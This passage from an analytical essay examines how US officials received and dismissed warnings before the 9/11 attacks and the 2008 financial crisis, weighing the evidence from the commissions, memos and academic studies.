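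In January 1996, the CIA set up a unit to study bin Laden, at first to trace terrorist money. Within about a year, the agency had learned that he led his own organisation, with its own commanders and targets. But when analysts updated the national estimate on terrorism in 1997, they gave bin Laden three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. They later wrote many good papers on narrower topics, but they produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the attacks.

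In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. That December George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a directive, "We are at war." Only a handful of people received it. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, thought the directive applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other intelligence agencies, because they believed they were already doing all they could.

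The broadest warning came from a commission on national security led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In September 1999 its members predicted that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers, and in early 2001 they proposed a new agency for homeland security. Their forecast covered the next 25 years and concerned attacks by states as well as terrorists, using weapons of mass destruction rather than airliners. In May 2001 Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a review of how the country would cope with such an attack. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*, that review was just getting under way on 11 September.

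### The millennium alert

The American government did treat al-Qaeda as an emergency for a few weeks at the end of 1999. On 30 November Jordanian intelligence overheard an associate of bin Laden tell a militant that "the time for training is over". Jordanian police arrested the militant and 15 others, and found 71 drums of acid for making bombs. On 14 December customs officers in Washington state arrested Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who had trained in Afghanistan and was bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport.

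Cabinet-level officials met constantly. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing about its investigations, briefed them in person. Local police and airport managers received a kind of intelligence they had not seen before. The commissioners thought the difference had two causes: people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the year, and Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week, so the threat was no longer an abstract one in secret reports.

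The alert achieved less than it seems to have, so it is weak evidence that the same effort in 2001 would have stopped the hijackers. The Jordanian arrests came before it. The customs inspector who picked out Ressam credited her training and experience, and the Commission found that the alert apparently played no part. On 3 January 2000 al-Qaeda tried to bomb an American warship at Aden, but the attackers had overloaded their boat and it sank. American officials did not learn of the attempt at the time. That same month, the CIA lost track of two of the future hijackers.

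### Clarke's memo of 25 January 2001

Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism on the National Security Council staff under Clinton and Bush, and later co-wrote a book about people whose warnings were ignored. Five days after Bush took office, Clarke sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser. *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (Elias, 2005) contains the memo and the testimony it led to.

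Clarke asked for an urgent meeting of the "principals", the cabinet-level officials responsible for national security. He wanted them to decide whether al-Qaeda was "a first order threat" or a modest one that alarmists had exaggerated, and he added that underestimating it would be a major error (Stanford CIS, 2005). He also wanted covert aid for the Northern Alliance, which was fighting the Taliban, and a decision on how to respond to the bombing of the destroyer *Cole*, which had killed 17 American sailors in October. A strategy paper attached to the memo set the goal of reducing al-Qaeda to a remnant within three to five years.

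Clarke's warning was strategic and gave no date, target or method. He based his statement that al-Qaeda had supporters inside the United States on past cases rather than new intelligence.

Clarke testified that he was told not to ask for a principals' meeting because his group now reported to the principals' deputies. The deputies considered al-Qaeda together with policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan, which took months. Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, told investigators that the Clinton policies "had run out of gas" and that they wanted a more comprehensive policy. The principals first met about al-Qaeda on 4 September and approved a new strategy with little discussion. Rice recalled telling Bush at some point that the strategy would take about three years to work.

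Tenet has also blamed the White House for delay. He later recalled that when the CIA proposed its own plan that spring, the administration replied that it did not want "the clock to start ticking", according to The Week's *Ex-CIA director, staff condemn Bush White House for failing to stop 9/11*. But according to the Commission's evidence, Tenet himself argued for settling the policy first when he brought Hadley draft legal authorities for covert action in March.

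The delay probably made little difference to the attacks. The four hijackers who flew the planes had all entered the United States by the end of 2000. Clarke answered "No" when a commissioner asked him whether there was "the remotest chance" that adopting all his recommendations the day after he sent them would have prevented the attacks.

### The summer of 2001

Reports that al-Qaeda was about to attack surged in the spring and peaked around the beginning of July. Between Bush's inauguration and 10 September, the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's secret digest for the president and a few senior officials, carried more than 40 articles related to bin Laden. On 28 June Clarke told Rice that a major attack, or a series of them, was likely in July. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, whose title quotes Tenet, gives the fullest account of the period. The History News Network's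 *Records Show Tenet Briefed Rice on Al Qaeda Threat* covers one of the meetings that followed these reports.

Officials acted on these reports abroad. In June American troops in six countries went to the highest level of alert, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. The United States and its partners launched operations against suspected al-Qaeda cells in 20 countries, which may have prevented attacks on two or three embassies. But Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was merely testing American reactions.

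The government did much less within the United States. On 5 July Clarke's group briefed officials from the aviation, immigration, customs and other domestic agencies. The briefing dealt mainly with threats overseas, and the officials left believing they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one. Two weeks later the acting director of the FBI told his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence after an attack, but did not ask them to look for a plot. Clarke later maintained that the domestic agencies had known an attack could come in the United States. Admirals Stark and Kimmel had disagreed similarly about what the war warning of November 1941 required.

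On 10 July Tenet and his counterterrorism chief, Cofer Black, were worried enough to ask Rice for an immediate meeting. The best-known account is Tenet's recollection in Whipple's *The Attacks Will Be Spectacular* (2015), quoted by ThinkProgress. A CIA officer, Rich Blee, predicted "significant terrorist attacks against the United States in the coming weeks or months", possibly several at once. When Rice asked what to do, Black struck the table and said the country should go on a wartime footing. In 2006 Rice said she did not recall the meeting. The New York Sun's *Records Confirm Rice Was Warned Prior to 9/11* reports that her spokesman confirmed it had taken place but told reporters the information "was not new".

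Both sides may be right, since the CIA officers had never been so emphatic but were summarising several weeks of reports and could not name a target. Black later told Whipple, in remarks reprinted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, that he still could not understand the lack of response. In the same interviews, Tenet remembered Blee saying at the end of July, "They're coming here." Blee was right if he said it, but Tenet was speaking fourteen years later, and Fischhoff's experiments are a good reason to trust documents from the time more than later memories.

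The President's Daily Brief of 6 August is the document closest to Blee's remark. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA responded with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the brief's 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

"Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" was mostly history. It reported that bin Laden had wanted to attack the United States since 1997, and cited an uncorroborated 1998 report from a foreign service that he wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of prisoners. It also mentioned "patterns of suspicious activity" consistent with preparations for hijackings, recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and a call to an American embassy in May about a group planning attacks with explosives. According to the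 article, the FBI had about 70 investigations related to bin Laden under way.

Bush told the commissioners that he found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody checked what the investigations involved. Neither Clarke's group nor the National Security Council met to discuss the article. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an attack inside the United States again before 11 September.

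By then some of the urgency had gone. The Fourth of July had passed without an attack, and on 27 July Clarke reported that the surge in intelligence had stopped, though another report suggested that al-Qaeda had only postponed its attack. The commissioners could not be sure that the summer's reports were related to the hijackings. Most of the reports concerned targets overseas, so officials who took every one literally might have strengthened embassies still further and left security at American airports unchanged.

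### The clues nobody put together

Officials well below those who read the President's Daily Brief had more specific information. In January 2000 the CIA followed a suspected terrorist, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a visa for the United States. Its officers lost him in Bangkok, and they did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist. In March they learned from a cable that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it.

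Al-Mihdhar later left the country. On 11 June 2001, a CIA analyst who knew about both men's American travel plans attended a meeting in New York where FBI agents looked at photographs from Kuala Lumpur. Nobody asked the analyst what he knew, and he did not tell them. Two days later al-Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

An FBI analyst working at the CIA understood the old cables on 21 August. The agencies put both men on the watchlist within days, and the FBI began to look for al-Mihdhar. But the FBI labeled its request to the New York office "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. Because of a misunderstanding about the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases, the agents who knew most about al-Qaeda could not join the search. The search went to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

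In July an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo about the "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators who were attending flight schools in Arizona. The agent suspected that bin Laden might be sending them, and recommended compiling a list of flight schools and checking the visas of applicants. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it, did nothing. The agent was worried about bombs on aircraft rather than suicide pilots, and the Commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot.

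On 15 August, FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who was paying to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. He had jihadist beliefs and could not explain the $32,000 in his bank account. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted a warrant to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters did not think the agents could connect him to a foreign terrorist group.

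During an argument about Moussaoui, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. He had no intelligence about such a plot and admitted he was trying to get headquarters "spun up". But a CIA cable of 24 August also described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". Tenet had heard about him the day before in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but regarded the case as the FBI's and did not mention it to the White House. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the case until 11 September.

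Two days after the attacks, Britain reported that Moussaoui had been in an al-Qaeda training camp. Ressam, who was by then cooperating with investigators, also recognised him. Either piece of information would have been enough to get the search warrant.

These were detection failures, because the agencies never turned the information they had into a warning. A warning might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi in time. It also thought that detaining them, or publicising Moussaoui's arrest, might have derailed the plot.

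### Why the threat did not seem to require more

Before 11 September, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Officials disagreed about whether it was a particularly vicious form of the terrorism they had known for decades or something entirely new. In a note to Rice on 4 September, Clarke wrote that one school of thought treated al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. Clarke plainly disagreed, but even he asked Rice to imagine hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

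The government's usual responses did not suit al-Qaeda either. The government could put individual terrorists on trial and threaten or fight hostile states, but al-Qaeda was more dangerous than any criminal gang and had no territory or citizens of its own to threaten.

Both the Clinton and Bush administrations put other matters ahead of al-Qaeda. When the government set its policy on al-Qaeda after the embassy bombings, Clinton was facing impeachment and preparing for a possible war with Serbia. Bush's advisers took office with plans for missile defence, China and the Persian Gulf. In May 2001 the Justice Department issued budget guidance that prioritised gun crime, drugs and civil rights and did not mention counterterrorism. The FBI's counterterrorism chief said he almost fell out of his chair when he read it. *Never Forgetting 9/11 Means Learning Lessons* (Scher, 2026) finds that in the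 48 hours before the attacks, the administration was still insisting that the country was spending enough on counterterrorism but not enough on missile defence. The administration had, however, asked Congress for 27 per cent more for the CIA's counterterrorism work.

Strong action also had little public support. The Commission found no major national survey from 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 that included a question on terrorism. Officials in both administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable, and no group of agencies formally considered one. Bush told the commissioners that without another attack on America, many people would have seen an invasion as "an ultimate act of unilateralism".

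Bush was probably right about that, but the political obstacles to war do not explain why officials neglected much cheaper precautions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have strengthened cockpit doors, expanded its no-fly lists or told crews to expect a different kind of hijacking. It did not examine what a suicide hijacking would require, so nobody in the government weighed these measures against their cost. By the standard in the first section, the government dismissed the warnings rather than making an informed decision not to act.

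### Competing explanations

The 9/11 Commission Report blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination is the most famous, but several officials had imagined something close to the attack. In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it partly because it seemed unrealistic. In August 1999 FAA analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among bin Laden's options, but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Their reasoning was sensible but, like Israel's Concept in 1973, it rested on a mistaken belief about what the enemy wanted.

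For the 25th anniversary of the attacks in 2026, the CIA released 69 documents that predate them. Edelson (2026), in *Before 9/11, the warnings were there*, singles out a warning that al-Qaeda could fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. The 9/11 Commission had already described a similar report from September 1998. Its source had walked into an American consulate in East Asia, and nobody could corroborate the claims. The release is a reminder of how many warnings there were, but it does little to change the explanation of why the government dismissed them.

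The 9/11 Commission Report's more useful criticism is that nobody turned these ideas into a list of signs to look for. Since Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed a method for preventing surprise attacks, which was to work out how an enemy might strike, identify the signs of preparation, collect information on them, and build defences. The CIA applied this method to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not to the use of aircraft as weapons. If analysts had listed training on large jets as a sign, the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would both have matched it.

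The plot was harder to detect than it seems in hindsight. Clarke testified that warnings about al-Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens or hundreds of thousands, and that a suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory. The FAA told the FBI that it was not unusual for Middle Eastern students to attend American flight schools, so a search for them would have produced many false alarms. But beginners who wanted to fly a 747 and had no plans to become pilots must have been much rarer.

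In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the failure of the CIA and FBI to adapt after the Cold War. She argued that they had not adapted because agencies resist change, politicians gain little by forcing it on them, and power in Washington is too divided. She counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence in reports published between the end of the Cold War and the attacks, and found that 268 of them led to no action. Many reform proposals are bad, so the count does not show how many of the recommendations would have helped.

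Zegart's theory explains why the same kind of mistake occurred under two presidents. It also fits the difference between the responses abroad and at home. Clarke's deputy told the Commission that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, whereas the domestic agencies had none and nobody told them to write one. The theory also fits the millennium alert, when pressure from senior officials made the FBI share information for a few weeks before it went back to its old habits. Even during those weeks, the CIA did not pass on what it knew about al-Mihdhar's visa.

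Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, reached a different conclusion in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He found that governments prevent attacks when they have tactical warning and receptive decision-makers, and that strategic warning rarely suffices. One of his examples is a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant among the plotters. According to Proctor, none of the 16 cases in Grønning and Stenslie's collection contradicts Dahl. The summer of 2001 also supports his finding, because officials quickly closed the embassy in Yemen after a specific threat but did little about vague threats at home.

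Small Wars Journal similarly classes the attacks as a tactical surprise, since the government had long known about al-Qaeda. But obtaining tactical warning requires analysts and shared information. According to its counterterrorism chief, the FBI had two analysts working on bin Laden threat information in 2001, and the head of a new CIA branch for strategic analysis of terrorism started work on 10 September. If leaders had responded to the strategic warning by adding analysts and giving clearer instructions to share information, the agencies would have had a better chance of obtaining the tactical warning that Dahl considers essential.

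Paul Pillar, a senior CIA counterterrorism analyst until 1999, later argued that the intelligence services had given ample strategic warning, that the Commission's account of their work was unfair, and that no service can expect to uncover every plot. The record supports much of his argument. Both presidents said that they had understood the danger. Moretti's *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks* cites Betts and the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman as blaming policymakers at least as much as analysts.

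However, Pillar had a personal stake in the argument, and the defence works much better for strategic warning than for the CIA's handling of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi. Some of the strategic analysis was also less alarming than he later implied. In a book published a few months before the attacks, Pillar called it a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism, because most terrorism was not like that. He was right about most terrorism, but a rare kind of attack can still do most of the damage. Al-Qaeda killed more than fifty times as many people on 11 September as it had killed Americans in all its earlier attacks.

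Congress still tends to treat the problem as one for the intelligence services. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which is mainly about the reforms made since 2001, describes the core challenge as making sure that those services can "detect, analyze, and disrupt threats". Better detection might have found al-Mihdhar, but it would not have given the FAA a plan for suicide hijackings, which the agency's own analysts had listed as a possibility two years before the attacks.

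## Warnings of financial crisis before 2008

Unlike al-Qaeda's plans, much of what went wrong in 2008 was public. Anyone could look up how fast house prices and mortgage debt were rising, and several well-placed people warned senior officials about parts of the problem years in advance. The officials usually gave reasons for disagreeing, often in public, so we can compare the warnings with their replies.

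In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly did, and lending between financial firms almost stopped. A deep recession followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, reported in January 2011 that more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had stopped looking for work. About four million families had lost their homes.

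### What failed

The crisis began with mortgage lending. During the housing boom, American lenders made more and more subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. Many lenders did not check incomes, and many loans had low initial payments that later jumped. While house prices rose, borrowers who fell behind could sell the house or take out a new loan. Prices peaked in 2006, and defaults climbed.

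Securitisation spread the losses to investors around the world. Lenders sold most of their subprime loans to banks, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers could repay. The banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Some investors took the first losses in return for higher interest, and rating agencies rated most of the remaining securities extremely safe. Those ratings depended on house prices not falling nationwide at once.

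Short-term funding turned the losses into a panic. Investment banks paid for many of their securities with money they borrowed overnight. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital, owed $383.6 billion, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion a night. When lenders began to doubt the securities that Bear Stearns offered as collateral, they could refuse to renew the loans the next morning. This was a bank run by other financial firms, and the deposit insurance that had ended earlier runs did not cover them.

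Derivatives made it hard to tell which firm would fail next. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. When derivatives trade on an exchange, a clearing house collects collateral from both sides and pays if one defaults. Firms arranged "over-the-counter" derivatives privately, mostly without a clearing house. AIG had used them to insure mortgage-related securities, with an exposure of $79 billion, and could not meet the demands for collateral when those securities lost value. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to learn what risks Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts posed.

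### Brooksley Born on derivatives

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that oversees futures markets. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC asked the public whether its rules for over-the-counter derivatives still suited a market that had more than doubled since 1994. The request, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), mentioned large recent losses but invited arguments for both looser and stricter rules, and stated that the agency had "no preconceived result in mind".

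Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day. In a joint statement from the U.S. Treasury (1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether Born's agency had authority over the market. They had already opposed her in private. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of an April meeting. According to the notes, which may not record the exact words, Rubin said the financial community was "petrified", and Greenspan worried that trading would move to London.

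Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, made the fullest case against Born. Under American law, futures contracts generally had to trade on an exchange. If the CFTC decided that privately arranged swaps were futures, some existing contracts might turn out to be illegal and unenforceable, so even asking the question could unsettle the market. Summers also argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the traders were mostly sophisticated institutions able to protect themselves, and that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show it was needed.

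The legal risk was real, but the demand for proof was much less reasonable, because Born was trying to collect the evidence that would have shown whether regulation was needed. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, noted a related problem in an internal email, writing that by the Treasury's argument "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private firms. Congress responded in October by barring the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from regulating over-the-counter derivatives for six months. Brooksley Born, the CFTC's chair, left office in June 1999. That November, a group of regulators that included Lawrence Summers, Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt recommended excluding many of these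 contracts from the agency's oversight, and in December 2000 President Clinton signed a law that shielded them from almost all regulation. The market's notional value, the sum used to calculate payments, grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, though the money at risk was far smaller.

Born was right that the market was large, opaque and untested. She did not predict a mortgage crisis, and derivatives on subprime securities hardly existed in 1998. Most of the market's later growth was in interest-rate contracts, which caused little trouble in 2008.

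Born's opponents also seem to have believed the market was dangerous, but they judged the remedy to be worse. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (Born, 1998) quotes Greenspan's remark that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested", which he made on 7 May, the day of the joint statement against her. He and his colleagues also stopped the inquiry that would have informed their decision.

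### Edward Gramlich on subprime lending

Edward Gramlich was a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1997 to 2005 and led its work on consumer protection. Around 2000 he privately suggested to Greenspan that the Federal Reserve send examiners into consumer-lending companies owned by banks' parent firms. Greenspan opposed the idea. He said in 2007 that the inspections would have required a very large staff, who might still have missed the deception, and that dishonest lenders could have advertised the inspections as a seal of approval. Gramlich did not take the proposal to the other governors, so his warning reached only one person who could act on it.

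The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 also allowed the Federal Reserve to ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender, including those it did not supervise. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the Fed only minimally revised its rules under the act. Its economists expected the 2001 revision to bring 38 per cent of subprime loans under the act's strictest protections. But lenders adjusted their terms to avoid the new thresholds, and by late 2005 the protections covered about 1 per cent.

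Gramlich worried about families losing their homes rather than banks failing, and in a 2004 speech he judged that subprime lending had done more good than harm. His book on the subject came out in 2007, when subprime lenders were already going bankrupt. Officials who accepted everything he said before then would have protected borrowers better but would have had no particular reason to worry about Lehman Brothers.

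### William White and the Bank for International Settlements on credit booms

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel serves the world's central banks and does research for them. William White, its chief economist, and his colleague Claudio Borio thought that central banks were paying too much attention to consumer prices. When inflation is low, central banks tend to keep interest rates low. Cheap credit pushes up the prices of houses and shares, which makes borrowers look safer and encourages banks to lend them more. This can continue for years and then reverse. White and Borio wanted central banks to raise rates during such booms even if inflation was low, and wanted regulators to make banks build up capital in good years. They presented the argument to the world's leading central bankers in August 2003, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

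Greenspan had answered this kind of argument at the same conference a year earlier. He thought bubbles were very hard to identify before they burst. He argued that small rises in interest rates would not stop one, and that a rise large enough to do so might cause the recession the central bank was trying to prevent. He preferred to wait and cut rates afterwards. This policy seemed to have worked, because the recession of 2001 had been mild even though share prices had crashed. Economists still disagree about using interest rates against bubbles, but Greenspan's answer did not address the other half of the proposal, making banks hold more capital.

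White and Borio gave no date for a crisis. A speaker at State Street's investor event *Predictable Financial Crises* (2023) recalled that the Basel research was "largely under the radar" and gave no simple numbers for how predictable a crisis was. The speaker's team later compiled a database of crises in 42 countries from the 1950s to 2016. They found that when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. White and Borio were therefore watching the right indicators, but a central bank that treated every such boom as the start of a crisis would have been wrong more often than right, at least over three years.

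### Raghuram Rajan on bankers' incentives

The Jackson Hole conference of August 2005 honoured Greenspan, who was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a paper on whether changes in finance had made the world riskier.

Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began by comparing how bankers and investment managers were paid. Bankers in the 1950s earned largely fixed salaries and had little to gain from taking risks. Modern investment managers earned much more in good years and lost less in bad ones, and investors compared them with their rivals. This tempted them to take "tail" risks, which are small chances of very large losses. For example, a manager could sell guarantees against default and collect the premiums for years with no apparent risk. AIG was doing much the same with mortgage securities. Managers also had a reason to copy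 each other, because one who failed along with everyone else could blame the market.

Rajan also doubted that banks could steady the system as they had in 1998. They kept some of the most complicated risks themselves and now depended on the same markets that might freeze. He concluded that there might be a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a "catastrophic meltdown". He suggested supervising a wider range of firms and requiring managers to keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they managed until a year after they left.

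Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in his prepared reply that new financial instruments had spread risk among more people and made the system more resilient (Kohn 2005, *Jackson Hole Conference*). He said lending had continued between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices fell sharply and defaults rose. Japan, he added, had suffered more from financial trouble than any other rich country, and it still relied on traditional banks. He also argued that firms that cared about their reputations would restrain their own managers, and that limits on pay would be easy to evade.

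This was a serious reply, but Rajan had already answered its main evidence. He had pointed out that a shock to share prices might do less damage than a shock to credit, and that a long calm does not rule out tail risks. From 2001 to 2003, the system had mostly faced a fall in share prices.

In the discussion that followed, Summers, by then president of Harvard, called the paper's premise "largely misguided". Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, partly defended Rajan. Even an official who was persuaded would not have known where to look first, because Rajan mentioned mortgages only as an example of loans that banks could now sell.

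### Why officials were unmoved

The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings after about five years. The Berkeley sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz studied the meetings from 2000 to 2007 in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*. They used topic modelling, in which a computer groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each discussion belongs to each group. They then read the most important passages themselves.

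Macroeconomics, meaning growth, inflation and employment, dominated the discussions throughout. Members also discussed house prices, subprime loans and securities, but as separate subjects. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), a summary from Economic Sociology, reports that as late as December 2007 they had surprisingly little idea that a serious financial crisis was developing. At that month's meeting Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, said he did not expect any major financial institution to come close to insolvency. *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the published version of the study, adds that members tended to interpret worrying facts positively.

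Golub, Kaya and Reay, in *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*, examined a wider range of documents and put more weight on inattention. Policymakers and staff knew about the relevant developments but seldom discussed them. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics website, only 12 of 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, whose near-collapse should have been the obvious lesson about derivatives and borrowed money.

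These studies are good evidence that the committee did not see how the parts of the problem were connected, but weaker evidence of why. The committee met to set interest rates, so growth and inflation would have dominated its meetings in any case, and the Federal Reserve handled bank supervision elsewhere. The researchers also knew in hindsight which subjects mattered.

The IMF made the same mistake. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, covers 2004 to 2007 and blames "groupthink", "intellectual capture" (staff deferred too readily to the experts whose policies they were supposed to assess), and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) reprints a press report of these findings,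 which adds that in the summer of 2008 the IMF's managers still thought the United States had "avoided a hard landing". The evaluation also found that Rajan's paper had little influence on the IMF's own work, although he ran its research department.

In their response, IMF staff (IMF 2011) listed reforms such as a regular early-warning exercise. They thought the larger challenge was ensuring that frank discussion of weaknesses continued, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". Financial warnings carry a risk that most military warnings do not, because an official who announces that a bank may fail can start a run on it.

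The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reached the harshest judgment, concluding that the crisis was avoidable, that officials had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs, and that regulators had ample power but chose not to use it. It blamed lobbying by the financial industry and widespread faith that markets would correct themselves. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Bernanke had told the commissioners that regulators could not have anticipated the "perfect storm" that occurred.

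Four of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's ten members disagreed, in two dissents listed on its *Conclusions* page. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas pointed out that countries with quite different regulators had also had housing bubbles, and put more weight on a worldwide surge of credit. Peter Wallison blamed American government policies to promote home ownership. Born was one of the six in the majority, so the Commission's view that the derivatives law of 2000 was a turning point is not an independent endorsement of her warning.

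The Commission also found that senior officials knew about the debate over a housing bubble but did not realise that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. This finding fits the transcripts better than the charge that officials ignored the danger. In July 2007 Bernanke cited estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion in subprime losses, an amount the American stock market could lose in a day. Officials who relied on such figures could accept that a housing crash was coming and still see no reason for emergency measures, unless they also understood how much of the financial system depended on overnight loans.

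### Did anyone predict it?

In March 2008 Rubin, by then at Citigroup, said that few people, if any, had anticipated the meltdown. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, set out to show that some had. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) begins with the problem that so many commentators make forecasts that some will always be right by luck.

Bezemer therefore counted only forecasters who met four conditions. They had to explain their reasoning, show how a fall in house prices would lead to a recession, and give some indication of timing. The forecast also had to be public and their own, rather than one credited to them later by someone else. Twelve people qualified, including the economists Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller, Dean Baker and Wynne Godley. Bezemer argued that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, whereas these twelve shared a concern with debt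 and with the difference between financial wealth and real assets.

Born, Gramlich, White and Rajan are not on the list. The people with the best access to senior officials had described weaknesses without forecasting when those weaknesses would matter, and most of the forecasters lacked that access.

Bezemer's conditions are also easier to meet than they look. The investment writer Kurt Richebächer qualified by saying in 2001, five years before prices peaked, that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future". Forecasters had to predict a recession but not a banking panic, and of those Bezemer quotes, only Shiller and the stockbroker Peter Schiff clearly refer to a crisis or serious trouble in the financial system. The Australian economist Steve Keen wrote in 2006 that the economy might already be in recession, but Australia avoided one in 2008 and 2009 by the usual definition.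 Fabius Maximus (2014), a blog on politics and economics, argues that Keen correctly saw the flaws in the financial system but missed the feature that made 2008 different from an ordinary bust.

Some of the best-known pessimists were also expecting a different crisis from the one that came. Roubini and Schiff both thought that foreigners would lose confidence in the dollar, and in early 2005 Roubini co-wrote a paper warning that the dollar could crash as soon as that year or the next. In the autumn of 2008, frightened investors rushed to buy dollars instead. A government that had acted on the warning might have raised interest rates, the usual defence of a falling currency, when the banks needed lower ones.

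The most precise forecast on the list came from Fred Harrison, a British commentator who wrote in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008. British house prices peaked in the autumn of 2007. Harrison relied on a theory that land prices follow a cycle of about 18 years, and a cycle that long gives very few chances to test the theory.

Bezemer did not count how often the twelve had been wrong, or how many other people who worried about debt had predicted crises that never came. *Why can't economists predict financial crises?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, observes that critics of mainstream economics have predicted repeat crises since 2008 and have been wrong. Bezemer also thanks one of the twelve, Michael Hudson, for helpful conversations, so his selection was not entirely independent of the people he selected. The twelve can fairly be said to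 have predicted a housing crash followed by a recession, but hardly anyone predicted the panic of September 2008.

### What a regulator could have done in 2005

By 2005, American house prices had risen further and faster than ever before, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter *All In*. That June, Greenspan told Congress that any bubbles were local. His view was reasonable given the history of house prices, which had not fallen substantially nationwide since the 1930s. About a fifth of new mortgages were subprime, and no regulator knew which firms would bear the losses if borrowers defaulted on those loans.

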